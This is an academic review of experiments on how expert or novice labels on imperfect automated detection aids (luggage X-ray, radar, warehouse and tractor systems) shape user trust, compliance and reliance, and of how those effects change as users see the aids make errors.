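# Expert and novice labels on imperfect automated systems: how user compliance changes over time

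## Compliance, reliance and what an expert label is

An automated aid examines something, such as an X-ray of a suitcase or a radar image of a battlefield, and reports whether a target is there. People act on its reports more often when they have read that it is an expert system rather than a novice one, even if the two perform identically. Experiments have produced different results on whether this advantage lasts once the aid has made some errors. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, Spain (2009) reported that the expert-labelled aid kept its advantage when it gave its confidence as a percentage. Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), however, found that the advantage faded and then reversed with an aid that answered only "present" or "absent".

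The label is text that participants read before they start. In Spain's experiment, half of the people who had an aid read about "Contrast Detector", the product of a small technical college, with a limited database and "relatively ineffective" algorithms. The other half read about "Super Contrast Detector", built by a leading military research firm and already used by the US Department of Defense in the Middle East. Both groups then got advice of the same quality. The novice group had therefore read an explicit claim that the algorithms were weak, not just a modest title. "Expert" and "novice" refer to how the aid was described, not to the user's skill or to any measured difference between the aids. Researchers also call such a description the aid's pedigree, the term that Madhavan (2005) used in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*.

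### Acting on an alarm and acting on silence

When a smoke detector sounds in an office and people leave, they comply with it. When it is silent and they carry on working without looking for smoke, they rely on it. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested this distinction after an experiment in which students monitored a simulated production process. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, then built a general analysis of warning systems on it. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, divided compliance into blind compliance, where a person leaves at the first sound, and verified compliance, where the person searches for fire before leaving.

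In principle, compliance should depend only on the share of alerts that are right, because a false alarm gives people reason to doubt the next alarm. Reliance should likewise depend only on the share of silences that are right, because a miss gives people reason to doubt the next silence. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this with 60 students, who looked at blurred grids of nine digits and judged whether a 3 was among them. Before each grid, a red cue warned of the target or a green cue gave the all-clear. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no significant effect on compliance with the red ones. Making the red cues less accurate, however, reduced reliance on the green ones. When 75% of red cues were right, the students placed no measurable reliance on green cues, though 90% of those were right. With about 15 people in each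 group, the study is weak evidence that the accuracy of green cues doesn't affect compliance, but the effect on reliance is clear enough to show that false alarms can reduce reliance as well as compliance.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Compliance and reliance are behaviours, which depend on more than this attitude. Operators may trust a system but not use it because they have no time to engage it or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. They may also follow a system more often without trusting it more. Schuler and Yang had 41 students steer a drifting circle with a joystick while an automated aid searched four photographs for human figures. The students could see only one of the two displays at a time, so checking an alert took them away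 from steering. They acted on 29% of alerts without checking in the first 25 trials and 54% in the last 25. Over the same period, their steering scores rose and their detection scores hardly changed. A growing sense that checking was not worth the lost steering time could explain this without any growth in trust.

Trust and behavior also differed in Spain's data. His participants rated their trust in each piece of advice from 1 to 5. Advice given with 50% confidence averaged 2.57 and advice given with 25% confidence averaged 2.49, which was not a significant difference in his test. Yet participants answered "target present" in 54% of trials at 50% confidence and 36% at 25%. They seem to have used the number as information about the image while trusting the diagnosis about equally little in both cases. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust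 drives dependence on an aid only where the operator faces a salient choice and runs some risk, and students who take part for course credit run very little. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a count of what people did, which is what the disagreement about expert labels concerns.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

A detection task has four possible outcomes. Reporting a target that is present is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a target when none is present is a false alarm, and answering "absent" in that case is a correct rejection. The same terms apply to the aid's verdicts, so a false alarm can be either the person's or the aid's.

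The hit rate is the share of target images to which a person answers "present", and the false-alarm rate is the same share for empty images. Neither rate alone measures skill, since anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by answering "present" every time. Signal detection theory separates skill from the inclination to answer "present". The theory assumes that every image leaves an impression of some strength, that targets leave stronger impressions on average, and that the person answers "present" whenever the impression passes a cut-off. The strengths form two overlapping bell curves, one for target images and one for empty images.

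Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The response criterion, written c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between them. Both come from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. z(50%) is 0, and z(84%) is about 1 because about 84% of the curve lies below one standard deviation above the mean. d′ is the difference between the two converted rates, and c is their average with the sign flipped. A negative c means a tendency to answer "present".

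Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the case of an observer with a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85%. These convert to 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5. If the same observer became cautious and moved to a c of +0.5, the hit rate would drop to about 69% and the false-alarm rate to about 7%, with d′ still at 2. The observer would be no worse at telling targets from empty images, only slower to answer "present". (The separation is clean only if both curves are normal and equally wide, an assumption that, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out, yes-or-no answers cannot test.)

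A label describes the aid but contains no information about which images hold targets, so its direct effect should be on c. People who believe they have an expert aid answer "present" to more of its alerts, which produces both more hits and more false alarms. Judged by hits alone, this would look like better detection. A label can also raise d′ indirectly if the aid is good and people had been ignoring it. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, students with the more accurate cues reached a d′ of 2.05 in their first aided block and 2.39 in their second, but they would have reached 3.03 by copying the cues without looking at the pictures.

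Wiczorek and colleagues also used c to measure compliance, by subtracting each person's c after an alert from their c without any aid. A result of zero means that the alert changed nothing. The subtraction avoids a flaw in simple percentages of agreement, which count people as compliant even if they would have reported the target without the alert. The flaw is less serious when comparing two labels. If people are randomly assigned to a label and both groups see similar images, their unaided judgement should be about equal, so the difference in agreement should come from the label.

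### How much compliance an aid deserves

An aid that is right on 70% of targets and 70% of non-targets is 70% reliable whatever the mix of the two, but the probability that one of its alerts is correct depends on how common targets are.

| In 100 images | 50 contain a target | 20 contain a target |
|---|---|---|
| Hits by the aid | 35 | 14 |
| False alarms by the aid | 15 | 24 |
| All alerts | 50 | 38 |
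| Share of alerts that are right | 70% | 37% |
| Misses by the aid | 15 | 6 |
| Correct rejections by the aid | 35 | 56 |
| Share of silences that are right | 70% | 90% |

The aid's d′ is about 1.05 and its c is 0 in both columns, but where targets are rare, nearly two in three of its alerts are false because so many more of the images are empty. A user who can make out nothing in the picture, and for whom a miss is as bad as a false alarm, should act on every alert in the left-hand column and on none in the right-hand one. Even when only 37% of alerts are correct, though, the user should still act on them if a miss is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm, which is surely true for bombs in luggage. Reliance is more justified when targets are rare, because the aid's silence is then more likely to be correct.

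The aid in Schuler and Yang's experiment had 21 hits, 11 misses, 9 false alarms and 59 correct rejections in 100 trials. It was right 80% of the time, but only 70% of its alerts were right, the same as for the 70%-reliable aid in the left-hand column. Comparing the reliability of the aids in two experiments therefore does not show whether their alerts were equally believable. Compliance may fall over a session because users are learning how often the alerts are right, so a fall is not in itself a failing. However, the students in Meyer's 2001 study only partly adjusted to the accuracy of the warnings and kept responding to uninformative ones to the end.

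### Binary and graded aids

A binary aid has two possible outputs, such as "present" and "absent" or an alarm and silence. A graded aid states how likely the target is, in levels or percentages. Research papers also call it a likelihood alarm display, after work by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz in 1988. Spain's aid was graded. It reported that a target could be present with 25%, 50% or 75% confidence, and these percentages matched how often targets appeared in the images.

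A binary aid usually contains a graded quantity too, but the designer has fixed the cut-off above which the alarm sounds. With a graded aid, the user sets the cut-off, so one person may act on anything from 50% upwards and another only from 75%. This changes what counts as an error. If a binary aid sounds on an empty image, it has made a false alarm, and feedback shows this at once. A graded aid that gives 25% for an empty image has not made a mistake, because three in four images rated 25% should be empty.

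Spain's aid never gave an "absent" verdict, so his experiment has no measure of reliance. He counted every "target present" answer on an aided trial as compliance, even when the aid gave only 25% confidence, which made "absent" the more likely answer. With a binary aid, compliance means agreeing with an alert. This overlaps a good deal with Spain's measure but is not quite the same.

### What can happen to the gap over time

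Suppose that in the first session people act on 80% of the alerts from an expert-labelled aid and 70% of those from a novice-labelled one. If the figures in the last session are 60% and 50%, the gap has lasted, although compliance with both aids has fallen by 20 points. If they are 55% and 55%, the gap has closed. If they are 50% and 60%, it has reversed. Falling compliance with the expert-labelled aid is therefore not by itself evidence that the label's effect has worn off. Compliance would have to fall faster with the expert-labelled aid than with the novice-labelled one, which statisticians call an interaction between label and session.

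The two aids perform identically, so users who learned their accuracy perfectly would end up treating them alike, and any initial gap in how they treated the two would close. If the gap lasts, users are still giving weight to the description after seeing the aids perform, or have not seen enough of their performance to set the description aside. A reversal is harder to explain, because learning would only bring the gap to zero.

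Averages over a whole experiment cannot show which of these has happened. A gap of 6 points in each of three sessions and a gap that shrinks from 12 to 6 to 0 both average 6 points. A non-significant interaction doesn't prove that a gap lasted, because a small experiment can easily miss a modest change. Group means can also misrepresent individuals. By the last quarter of Schuler and Yang's experiment, 31 of the 41 students were acting without checking on either more than 90% or fewer than 10% of alerts, split almost equally between the two, so the average of 54% described hardly any of them. In a group like that, a gap of a few points may come from two or three people who have given up on the aid.

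## How an expert label raises compliance before users see errors

Before the first trial, users know only what they have read or heard about an aid. That description affects how accurate they expect the aid to be, which affects how much they trust it, and trust affects how readily they act on its first alerts. Experimenters have measured each link, but rarely all three in the same people.

### What the participants read

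The two descriptions in Spain's experiment followed the same outline and differed on nearly every point.

| | Contrast Detector | Super Contrast Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aid | Novice | Expert |
| Technology | Builds on ten years of military target detection | Builds on the same technology but "far exceeds" it |
| Developer | Small technical college in the Midwest with a small department in the field | The nation's top military research firm, in Washington, D.C., with a highly specialised department |
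| Database of weapons and targets | Limited | Extensive |
| Algorithms | "Relatively ineffective" | "Highly effective" |
| Recent tests | Accuracy, dependability and robustness below the military standard | Accuracy, dependability and robustness that set the standard |
| Field use | Department of Defense considering limited field tests | Department of Defense using it in the Middle East |

People who trusted Super Contrast Detector more based their trust on test results as well as a title, and they would have been right to do so if the results had been real. Neither group read an accuracy figure, so both had to guess how often the aid would be correct.

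Spain wanted the descriptions to differ in content but not in style. He had 20 people rate, from 1 to 5, how comparable the paired passages were in language, grammar, sentence construction and length. All the pairs averaged at least 4 except the one on technology, which averaged 3.1. He rewrote that pair, and ten more raters then gave every pair an average of at least 4. Before starting the experiment, participants had to answer five questions correctly, four of them about the aid's name, its expert or novice status, the size of its database and its use in the Middle East. His results therefore show how a description affects people who have all taken it in, but a designer can't expect every user to take in a paragraph in a manual.

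Both groups also read that the aid might not always be correct because of the "fog of war", and that the final decision was theirs. The expert description was very flattering but didn't promise perfection. In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) used a favourable description that promised no errors. Their aid was a warehouse system that signals when a truck is full. Some participants read about the SRT-2, an industry leader from a company founded for this work in 1975, which they could expect to run with "no performance errors". Others read about the SRT-1, an untested first prototype from a company that had entered the field in 2000, which would probably perform at a low level and make some errors. These texts don't use the words "expert" and "novice", but the contrast is the same kind as Spain's. The favourable text is more extreme than Spain's in one respect,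 because a single mistake would disprove its promise.

### How the description changes expected performance

Mayer and colleagues first checked whether such descriptions change what people expect. In Study 1, 53 students estimated how often automated systems in general work as intended. About ten minutes later, an experimenter read them either a favourable or an unfavourable description of a warehouse system, and the students estimated how well that system would perform.

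| Description | Students | Automation in general | The described system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 26 | 90.25% | 95.17% |
| Unfavourable | 27 | 87.18% | 71.52% |

The groups did not differ significantly at the start, but after the descriptions they were almost 24 points apart. The unfavourable description lowered expectations by about 16 points, while the favourable one raised them by only 5. Expectations that start at 90% have little room to rise, so this difference does not show that the unfavourable description was three times as powerful. The changes in expected errors were proportionally similar. The favourable description roughly halved the errors students expected in 100 cases, from 10 to 5, and the unfavourable one slightly more than doubled them, from 13 to 28.

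Another weakness of the before-and-after comparison is that the two questions were about different things. Students who had a particular system in mind when they answered the first question named systems such as cash machines and car navigation. These are familiar and work well, so some students might have expected less of an unfamiliar warehouse system regardless of what they read about it. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem because both answered the same questions in the same order.

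Expectations also varied less after the favourable description, with a standard deviation of about 4 points, than after the unfavourable one, where it was 20 points. Almost everyone who read the favourable text expected near-perfect performance, while people who read the unfavourable text disagreed widely about how poor the performance would be.

Study 1 had no group with a neutral description, so it cannot show how much of the gap between its groups came from praise and how much from criticism. In their second study, Mayer and colleagues described a collision-avoidance system for tractors to about 20 students and added a third group. This group read only that the system was highly reliable but might make errors, with an explanation of false alarms and misses. It expected the system to detect 77% of obstacles, compared with 86% in the favourable group and 59% in the unfavourable group. Only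 the unfavourable group differed significantly from the other two. The sample is tiny, but the pattern suggests that people already expect automation to work well, and that much of the gap between expert and novice labels comes from the novice label lowering that expectation.

### Trust before any experience of the aid

Spain measured trust after participants had read the description but before their practice trials. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I can trust CONTRAST DETECTOR" from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 4.82 for the expert-labelled aid and 3.64 for the novice-labelled aid, on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. The difference is slightly more than one standard deviation, which is large for an effect of a page of text.

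However, part of this difference may reflect reading comprehension. One statement said the aid was likely to be dependable, and participants had just read that tests found its dependability either below the standard or good enough to set the standard. They could agree or disagree by repeating the description, without forming an attitude that would last when they faced an unclear radar image. The questionnaire shows that participants understood and broadly accepted what they had read, but not whether they would act on it.

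Lee and See distinguish three routes to trusting automation. On the analytic route, a person watches the system work and reasons about when it is reliable. This takes the most effort because the person must accurately estimate its reliability across many situations. On the analogical route, the person puts the system in a category, using a brand name or a colleague's opinion, and trusts it as they would trust other members of that category. On the affective route, trust depends on how the system makes the person feel. Spain gives the example of Kim and Moon (1998), who found that the colours and text of banking websites influenced trust in them.

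Before users have seen an aid perform, a label must work mainly by analogy. People follow human advice more when they believe it comes from an expert, and they can apply the same category to machines. This is not irrational, because reputation usually reflects some difference in quality. Here, however, the experimenters removed that connection by giving both labels to the same aid. Participants could discover this only analytically, by observing the aid's performance over many trials.

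The elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion by Petty and Cacioppo (1981), concerns how closely people examine a message. As Spain summarises it, people who are motivated and confident in their ability to analyse advice weigh its content (the central route), while less motivated people rely on surface cues such as the adviser's presumed expertise (the peripheral route). A label should therefore have the most influence on people who are not examining the advice.

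The model fits written arguments better than detection aids. A verdict of "target present" contains no reasoning to examine, so even a diligent user can only check it against the image. If the image is too noisy to judge, motivation makes little difference, and the expert or novice label is one of the few cues left.

### People who followed an expert system that was always wrong

Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, applied the elaboration likelihood model to advice from a computer. In Spain's account of the experiment, participants decided on sentences in three law cases. They had an attorney's notes, which always contained the correct answer, and the advice of an expert system, which was always wrong. Of the 71 participants, 36 agreed with the expert system every time. They reported less mental effort, scored lower on a recall test, and found the cases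 easier than the other 35 did. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had simply trusted the system.

Half of the participants accepted wrong advice every time, even though the right answer was available, and the recall scores are good evidence that they had not read carefully. The experiment is weak evidence about expert labels, though, because it had no novice system for comparison, as Spain points out. These people might have followed a computer with a modest description just as often. "Expert system" was also the ordinary technical name for programs that apply rules taken from specialists, so participants may not have heard it as praise.

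Dijkstra also did not assign people to make more or less effort. Those who always agreed may have been bored or wanted to finish, and might have accepted any advice that saved them work. They would still have been taking the peripheral route, but the cue they used may not have been expertise.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998), did vary the stated source of the advice. The 84 participants judged expert systems to be more objective and rational than human advisers when both gave the same arguments, so the difference must come from beliefs about the source. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice was attributed to an expert system and written as production rules, the if-then format such programs use. But the experiment compared machines with people, not expert with novice labels, and the reported effects are on beliefs, so they don't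 show whether people would follow the adviser they considered more objective.

### Expert labels when a human adviser disagrees

A label may affect users differently when they have a second adviser. Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019), in *Who's the real expert here?*, asked participants to choose a route for a military convoy through an area with roadside bombs and insurgent activity. Each participant had a human and an automated adviser, and the experimenters varied the stated expertise of each. Participants generally trusted the human more, even when the automated adviser's description made it sound like an expert. They favoured the automated adviser only when its stated expertise was far greater than the human's.

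Stated expertise therefore raised trust in the machine, despite a preference for the human adviser. This preference can be consistent with the 1998 finding that people consider computers more objective and rational, because objectivity is only one reason to trust an adviser, and people choosing a convoy's route may care more about judgement or responsibility. The tasks also differed, because Pearson and colleagues presented the two advisers side by side, which invites a direct comparison.

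Their participants' trust ratings strongly predicted whose advice they relied on. This supports the idea that trust leads to reliance, at least when people choose between advisers. In a detection task with one aid, users choose between the aid and their own judgement.

### From trust to the first decisions

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), whose theory Spain summarises, proposed that operators depend on automation when they think it is more reliable than they are. Lee and Moray (1994) found evidence for a comparison of this kind. Trust alone did not predict whether people would choose automatic or manual control, and the best predictor was the difference between their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the process by hand. An expert label can make the automation seem more reliable but has no obvious effect on how reliable users think they are themselves.

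The expectations in Study 1 of Mayer and colleagues illustrate how a label might change a decision. Suppose one user believes an aid is right 95% of the time and another believes it is right 72% of the time, and both think it is equally accurate on targets and empty images. An alert would multiply the first user's estimated odds of a target by 95/5, or 19, and the second user's by 72/28, or about 2.6.

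Suppose that both users, after looking at the image, think the odds are 5 to 1 against a target. After an alert, the first user should think the odds are nearly 4 to 1 in favour, and the second should still think they are about 2 to 1 against. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the first should answer "present" and the second "absent". Both should follow the alert if the image gives no clue either way, and neither should if they thought the odds were 50 to 1 against before the alert. A label should therefore matter most on images where the user leans towards "absent" but isn't sure.

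Real users probably don't calculate like this, but their early behaviour shifts in the expected direction. In their third study, Mayer and colleagues had 60 students match barcodes on incoming packages while the warehouse system monitored the loading of a truck. Students could check the truck themselves, but doing so hid the barcodes. In the last stage of practice, the system handled five trucks without an error. In the first block of 40 trucks after practice, which lasted about 20 minutes, it was right 90% of the time.

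In that block, students who had read the favourable description depended on the system 58% of the time, compared with 40.5% for those who had read the unfavourable one. These figures combine compliance and reliance. For compliance alone, Mayer and colleagues report a difference of about 16 points, but the group averages in the same passage, 48% and 39%, differ by only 9. The larger figure is more credible because averaging it with the 20-point gap in reliance gives 18 points, close to the overall gap of 17.5.

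The gap appeared even though all the students had just watched the system work perfectly five times in practice. Those successes were not enough to cancel a description of it as an unreliable prototype. However, the first block includes some behaviour after errors, since a system that is right 90% of the time makes about four mistakes in 40 trucks. Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) also found greater initial compliance with an expert-labelled aid when the aid was 70% reliable, but not when it was 90% reliable.

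A third group of students in the warehouse experiment read that the system was very reliable but could make false alarms and misses, with an example of each. They expected about the same accuracy as the favourable group, yet they depended on the system only 35% of the time, no more than the unfavourable group. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the explanation of errors made students better at recognising them. If so, a description can change how closely people watch for errors even when it doesn't change how many they expect.

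This result also makes it harder to tell which label has the effect. The unfavourable description stood out in people's expectations in the tractor study, while the favourable one stood out in their behaviour in the warehouse study. The third group's text was not neutral in either study, since it alone taught people about types of error. A fair test would need a description without praise, criticism or a lesson on false alarms. Spain's experiment cannot settle the question either, because his control group had no aid.

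The effect also seems to depend on the user. Mayer and colleagues ran the same experiment with 60 older adults (average age about 71). In the first block, they depended on the system roughly 73% of the time, compared with 45% for the students. Among the older adults, the favourable and unfavourable groups differed by less than 5 points, which was not significant, but responses varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People who rely heavily on an aid from the start may also have less room to show a preference.

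Merritt and Ilgen (2008) offer further evidence that beliefs about a system affect how people use it. According to Spain, their participants screened simulated luggage with an imperfect aid. Some read beforehand that it was accurate, predictable and dependable, and others that it was inaccurate, unpredictable and prone to breakdowns. Trust predicted how often they used the aid, and their perceptions of its characteristics influenced trust more than its actual characteristics did. But participants answered the trust questionnaire after the task, so using the aid often may have led them to report more trust, rather than the reverse.

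### Noticing the first errors

Expectations may also affect what users notice once the task begins. In an experiment cited by Mayer and colleagues, Cantor and Mischel (1977) told people to expect information about extraverts or introverts, then gave them ten statements. Those who expected extraverts were later more confident that they had seen extraverted traits that were not in the statements. If users remember an aid's performance in the same way, those with an expert-labelled aid may remember more early successes than it had.

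Users who are told a system is an expert may also miss its early failures. Mayer and colleagues describe a failure-detection experiment by Chappell (1997) in which some participants practised for a day with a system that never failed. The next day, all participants used a version that was 90% reliable, and those who had practised were less likely than newcomers to detect its first failures. Their high expectations came from experience rather than a description, so the result may not apply to labels. If it does, it would matter most where users must discover errors for themselves. In Spain's experiment, participants learned after every trial whether their own answer was correct, so they could immediately work out whether a target had been there.

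## Experiments with present-or-absent aids, where the expert advantage faded

In the experiment by Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), participants screened 200 simulated X-ray images of luggage and decided whether to stop each bag for a hidden weapon or let it pass. For every bag, an adviser told them whether it contained a weapon. Some participants had a human adviser and others an automated one. The experimenters described the adviser as either an expert or a novice and set its accuracy at either 70% or 90%.

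Spain writes that when the automated aid was 70% reliable, participants at first complied more with the expert-labelled aid. The difference faded as they learned how accurate the aid was, and by the end they complied more with the novice-labelled one. Mayer and colleagues, who also describe the experiment, add that participants at first relied more on the expert-labelled aid too, and that the label had no effect on compliance or reliance when the aid was 90% reliable.

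The result at 90% is odd because participants knew only the aid's description when they saw the first bag, so the label should have influenced them equally whether the aid was going to be right 70% or 90% of the time. "Initial" compliance is therefore probably an average over a first block of bags, during which participants had already started to learn. If that block had 40 bags, participants with the 90%-reliable aid would have received about 36 correct verdicts, perhaps enough to convince them that a "novice" was worth following. Those with the 70%-reliable aid would have received about 12 wrong verdicts and still complied more if the aid had the expert label, so the label's influence would have lasted through quite a few errors before it faded. The difference between 70% and 90% could also be due to chance.

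Neither summary gives the number of participants, the share of bags that held a weapon, or compliance and reliance block by block. If weapons were rare, most alerts from a 70%-reliable aid would have been wrong, and participants should have learned to doubt the alerts whatever the label. The summaries also leave out whether participants found out after each bag if they had been right. Without that feedback, they could have noticed only the errors they spotted themselves.

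### Whether the novice-labelled aid overtook the expert-labelled one

Spain describes a reversal, whereas Mayer and colleagues report only that participants with the expert-labelled aid reduced their compliance and reliance after experiencing its errors. They compare this result with their own warehouse experiment, in which they believed the effect of the description had worn off. The two accounts are compatible, because a reversal would require compliance with the expert-labelled aid to fall below compliance with the novice-labelled aid. But the fall could also have stopped when compliance with the two aids was equal.

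There are two reasons to take Spain's version seriously. Madhavan, the first author of the luggage experiment, was on the committee that approved his dissertation and had an opportunity to correct his description of the experiment. Participants' beliefs also fit a reversal. According to Spain, those with a 70%-reliable aid thought it was more reliable if it had the novice label, although the two aids were equally accurate. Those with a 90%-reliable aid thought the expert-labelled one was more reliable.

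Spain gives no figures for the last block, so the novice-labelled aid's lead could have been small or large. The block-by-block results in the original article should settle this, but the article is not freely available, so the evidence for the reversal comes only from Spain's account. The evidence that the expert-labelled aid lost its early advantage is stronger, because both accounts describe a fall in its use.

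At 90%, participants rated the expert-labelled aid as more reliable but did not follow it more often, which shows that a label can change what people think of an aid without changing what they do. They may have believed that both aids were right most of the time, and so made the same decision about most bags with either one.

### Expert machines compared with expert humans

Madhavan's 2005 dissertation, which Wiegmann supervised, describes a luggage-screening study with the same three factors. Its abstract compares automated and human advisers with the same label. Participants depended more on novice-labelled automation than on novice-labelled humans. But when expert-labelled automation made errors, participants' compliance and reliance dropped significantly relative to expert-labelled humans.

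If participants had treated errors only as evidence of an adviser's accuracy, the same errors should have lowered their opinion of a human and a machine equally. The larger drop for expert-labelled automation suggests that they also reacted to something else, perhaps a broken expectation that expert machines rarely fail, which researchers call the perfect automation schema. Another possible explanation is that participants began by following the expert machine more than the expert human, so their compliance with the machine had to drop further to reach the level that the advisers' accuracy justified.

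Madhavan reports that participants always trusted automation more than humans, even though they came to use expert-labelled automation less. Pearson and colleagues modelled their descriptions of advisers on those of Madhavan and Wiegmann, but their participants, who planned a convoy's route with human and automated advisers available at the same time, generally trusted the human more. A preference for machines over humans is therefore too inconsistent to explain why an expert label loses its effect.

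The comparison in the abstract can't confirm the reversal, because it is between machines and humans with the same label. Participants could have used expert-labelled automation less than expert-labelled humans but still more than novice-labelled automation.

### Checking a tractor's collision alarm

Mayer and colleagues tested the informal claim that a favourable description affects people only until the system's first failure. In their Study 2, students used the arrow keys to keep a drifting green square inside a box while a simulated tractor drove through a cornfield. When the collision-avoidance system detected an obstacle, it displayed "AVOID", and the student pressed Enter to steer around it. Students could hold down the space bar to look at the field, but couldn't control the square while doing so. They lost an acre of crop for each collision and each unnecessary manoeuvre.

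Some students heard that the system was a proven industry product, others that it was a prototype, and others that it was highly reliable but could make false alarms and misses. Mayer and colleagues call the last description standard because experimenters often give participants such instructions. Every student actually used a 90%-reliable system, which made 12 errors in 120 events over 30 minutes. For some students the errors were false alarms and for others they were misses, apart from one error of the opposite type at the end.

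Students who had heard the favourable description looked at the field an average of 2.2 times in the half hour, compared with 30.6 times for the unfavourable description and 33.3 for the standard one. With so few looks, the favourable group can't have caught many of the 12 errors in time, so they must have discovered most of them by losing an acre. They rarely checked the field despite these losses. Dependence on the system dipped after an error and then recovered, and it remained much higher in the favourable group to the end of the session.

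This is direct evidence against the claim that the first failure cancels the effect of the description, but it comes from only 13 students. Mayer and colleagues lost the data of seven others, all in the false-alarm condition, when the simulator malfunctioned. They also excluded two students who had checked far more often than the rest, because they were more than one standard deviation from the mean. That criterion is loose, since about a third of a normal distribution lies that far out. One of the two had heard the favourable description, so excluding that student partly accounts for the low average of 2.2. Mayer and colleagues call these results preliminary. The experiment also has no separate measure of compliance, because they counted all looks at the field together, whether or not the alarm had sounded.

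### Eighty minutes in a simulated warehouse

In Study 3, Mayer and colleagues used a larger sample and a longer task to find out when the effect would fade. They recruited 60 students and 60 older adults, and assigned 20 people from each age group to each description. Participants managed 160 trucks in four blocks of 40, each block lasting about 20 minutes. The system was 90% reliable in the first three blocks and 60% reliable in the fourth, and nobody told participants about its reliability or the change. Half of the participants used a system that made only false alarms, announcing that a truck was full when it wasn't, and the other half used one that made only misses.

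The gap in students' behaviour described earlier appeared in the first block and lasted through about four errors. Mayer and colleagues found no significant effect of the description on compliance or reliance in any later block, and concluded that the effect had disappeared by the second. The compliance averages are less clear-cut.

| Compliance | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, favourable description | about 70% | 62.1% | 58.0% |
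| Students, unfavourable description | about 54% | 46.6% | 47.5% |
| Students, standard description | about 49% | 54.6% | 54.3% |
| Students, favourable minus unfavourable | 15.8 points | 15.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Older adults, favourable description | 81.8% | 77.1% | 73.3% |
| Older adults, unfavourable description | 81.1% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| Older adults, standard description | 62.3% | 60.3% | 57.5% |
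| Older adults, favourable minus unfavourable | 0.6 points | −3.0 points | −4.1 points |

(The students' averages for the first block are reconstructions, because the printed ones conflict with the reported differences between the groups, as noted earlier. Averages of about 70%, 54% and 49% fit those differences and also the averages for false alarms and misses in the same block.)

Among students, the gap between the favourable and unfavourable descriptions was almost identical in the first and second blocks. It lost statistical significance in the second mainly because the test covered all three groups together, and the standard group had moved from the bottom to the middle, which reduced the overall differences among them. By the third block, the gap had narrowed by about a third.

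With only 20 students per description, the estimates of the gap are also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published averages and test statistics, run from roughly −2 to 33 points in the second block and −7 to 28 points in the third. Mayer and colleagues tested each block separately and report no test of whether the gap changed between blocks, which a claim of fading needs. Spain, who cites the experiment as Mayer (2008), writes that the two groups did not differ in dependence by the end of the session, but it would be safer to say that they did not differ significantly.

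The fourth block is better evidence that the gap closed. Mayer and colleagues don't report compliance for each description here, but their test statistics imply that no two groups of students were more than about 10 points apart. Students also varied much less within each group than before, which makes the comparison more precise. By then the students had managed 120 trucks, and the system was making about 16 errors in 40, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time from that of a much less reliable system.

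Among students, the favourable group complied more than the unfavourable group in all three blocks with published averages, so these results show no reversal, only an expert advantage that shrank and may have disappeared by the end. Among older adults, the two groups started level, so there was no expert advantage to reverse. The unfavourable group then moved ahead by only 3 or 4 points, while the standard deviation within each group was 34 to 38 points.

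Reliance among students followed a similar course. In the first block, it was 46% for the favourable description, 26% for the unfavourable one and 21.5% for the standard one. The overall difference was significant, though the difference between the favourable and unfavourable descriptions narrowly missed significance. The differences were not significant in any later block, although the test came closer to significance in the third block than in the second.

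The standard group's behaviour is harder to explain. These students, who had learned beforehand what false alarms and misses were, complied least in the first block, but their compliance then rose by about 5 points while compliance in both other groups fell. People who expect errors may be less discouraged by them. Mayer and colleagues cite an experiment by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu (2002) in which pilots who knew their system was imperfect reduced their reliance less after errors than pilots who did not. But a rise of 5 points in a group of 20 is weak support for this idea, and older adults in the standard group showed no such rise.

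### What users learned from false alarms and misses

Participants in the warehouse learned from the system's errors. The type of error affected their compliance more over time, while the influence of the description faded or at least became harder to detect.

| Compliance | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's reliability | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Students, false alarms only | 47% | 39% | 35% | 34% |
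| Students, misses only | 68% | 70% | 72% | 79% |
| Older adults, false alarms only | 63% | 56% | 50% | 55% |
| Older adults, misses only | 87% | 89% | 89% | 93% |

People whose system made only misses had good reason to comply, because every alert they got was correct. The others learned that an alert could be wrong. Among students, the difference in compliance grew from 21 points in the first block to about 45 in the last. Even in the first block, it was larger than the difference between the favourable and unfavourable descriptions.

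The students with false alarms were right to become more cautious. The compliance figures appear to count only alerts that participants acted on without looking inside the truck. Dispatching a full truck earned 100 points, and dispatching one before it was full lost 200. If 90% of alerts were right, a student who acted on all of them without looking would average 70 points per truck (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200). A student who looked first would earn the full 100, minus any points lost on the barcode task, where each correct match earned 10. Looking was worthwhile unless it made the student miss more than three matches.

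When the system became only 60% reliable, acting on every alert without looking would have lost an average of 20 points per truck, but the students with false alarms reduced their compliance by only about 1 point. They may have settled by then into a routine of always or never checking. Behaviour late in a session is therefore an imperfect guide to the aid's current accuracy, and a gap in compliance between the expert and novice labels could persist through habit as well as belief.

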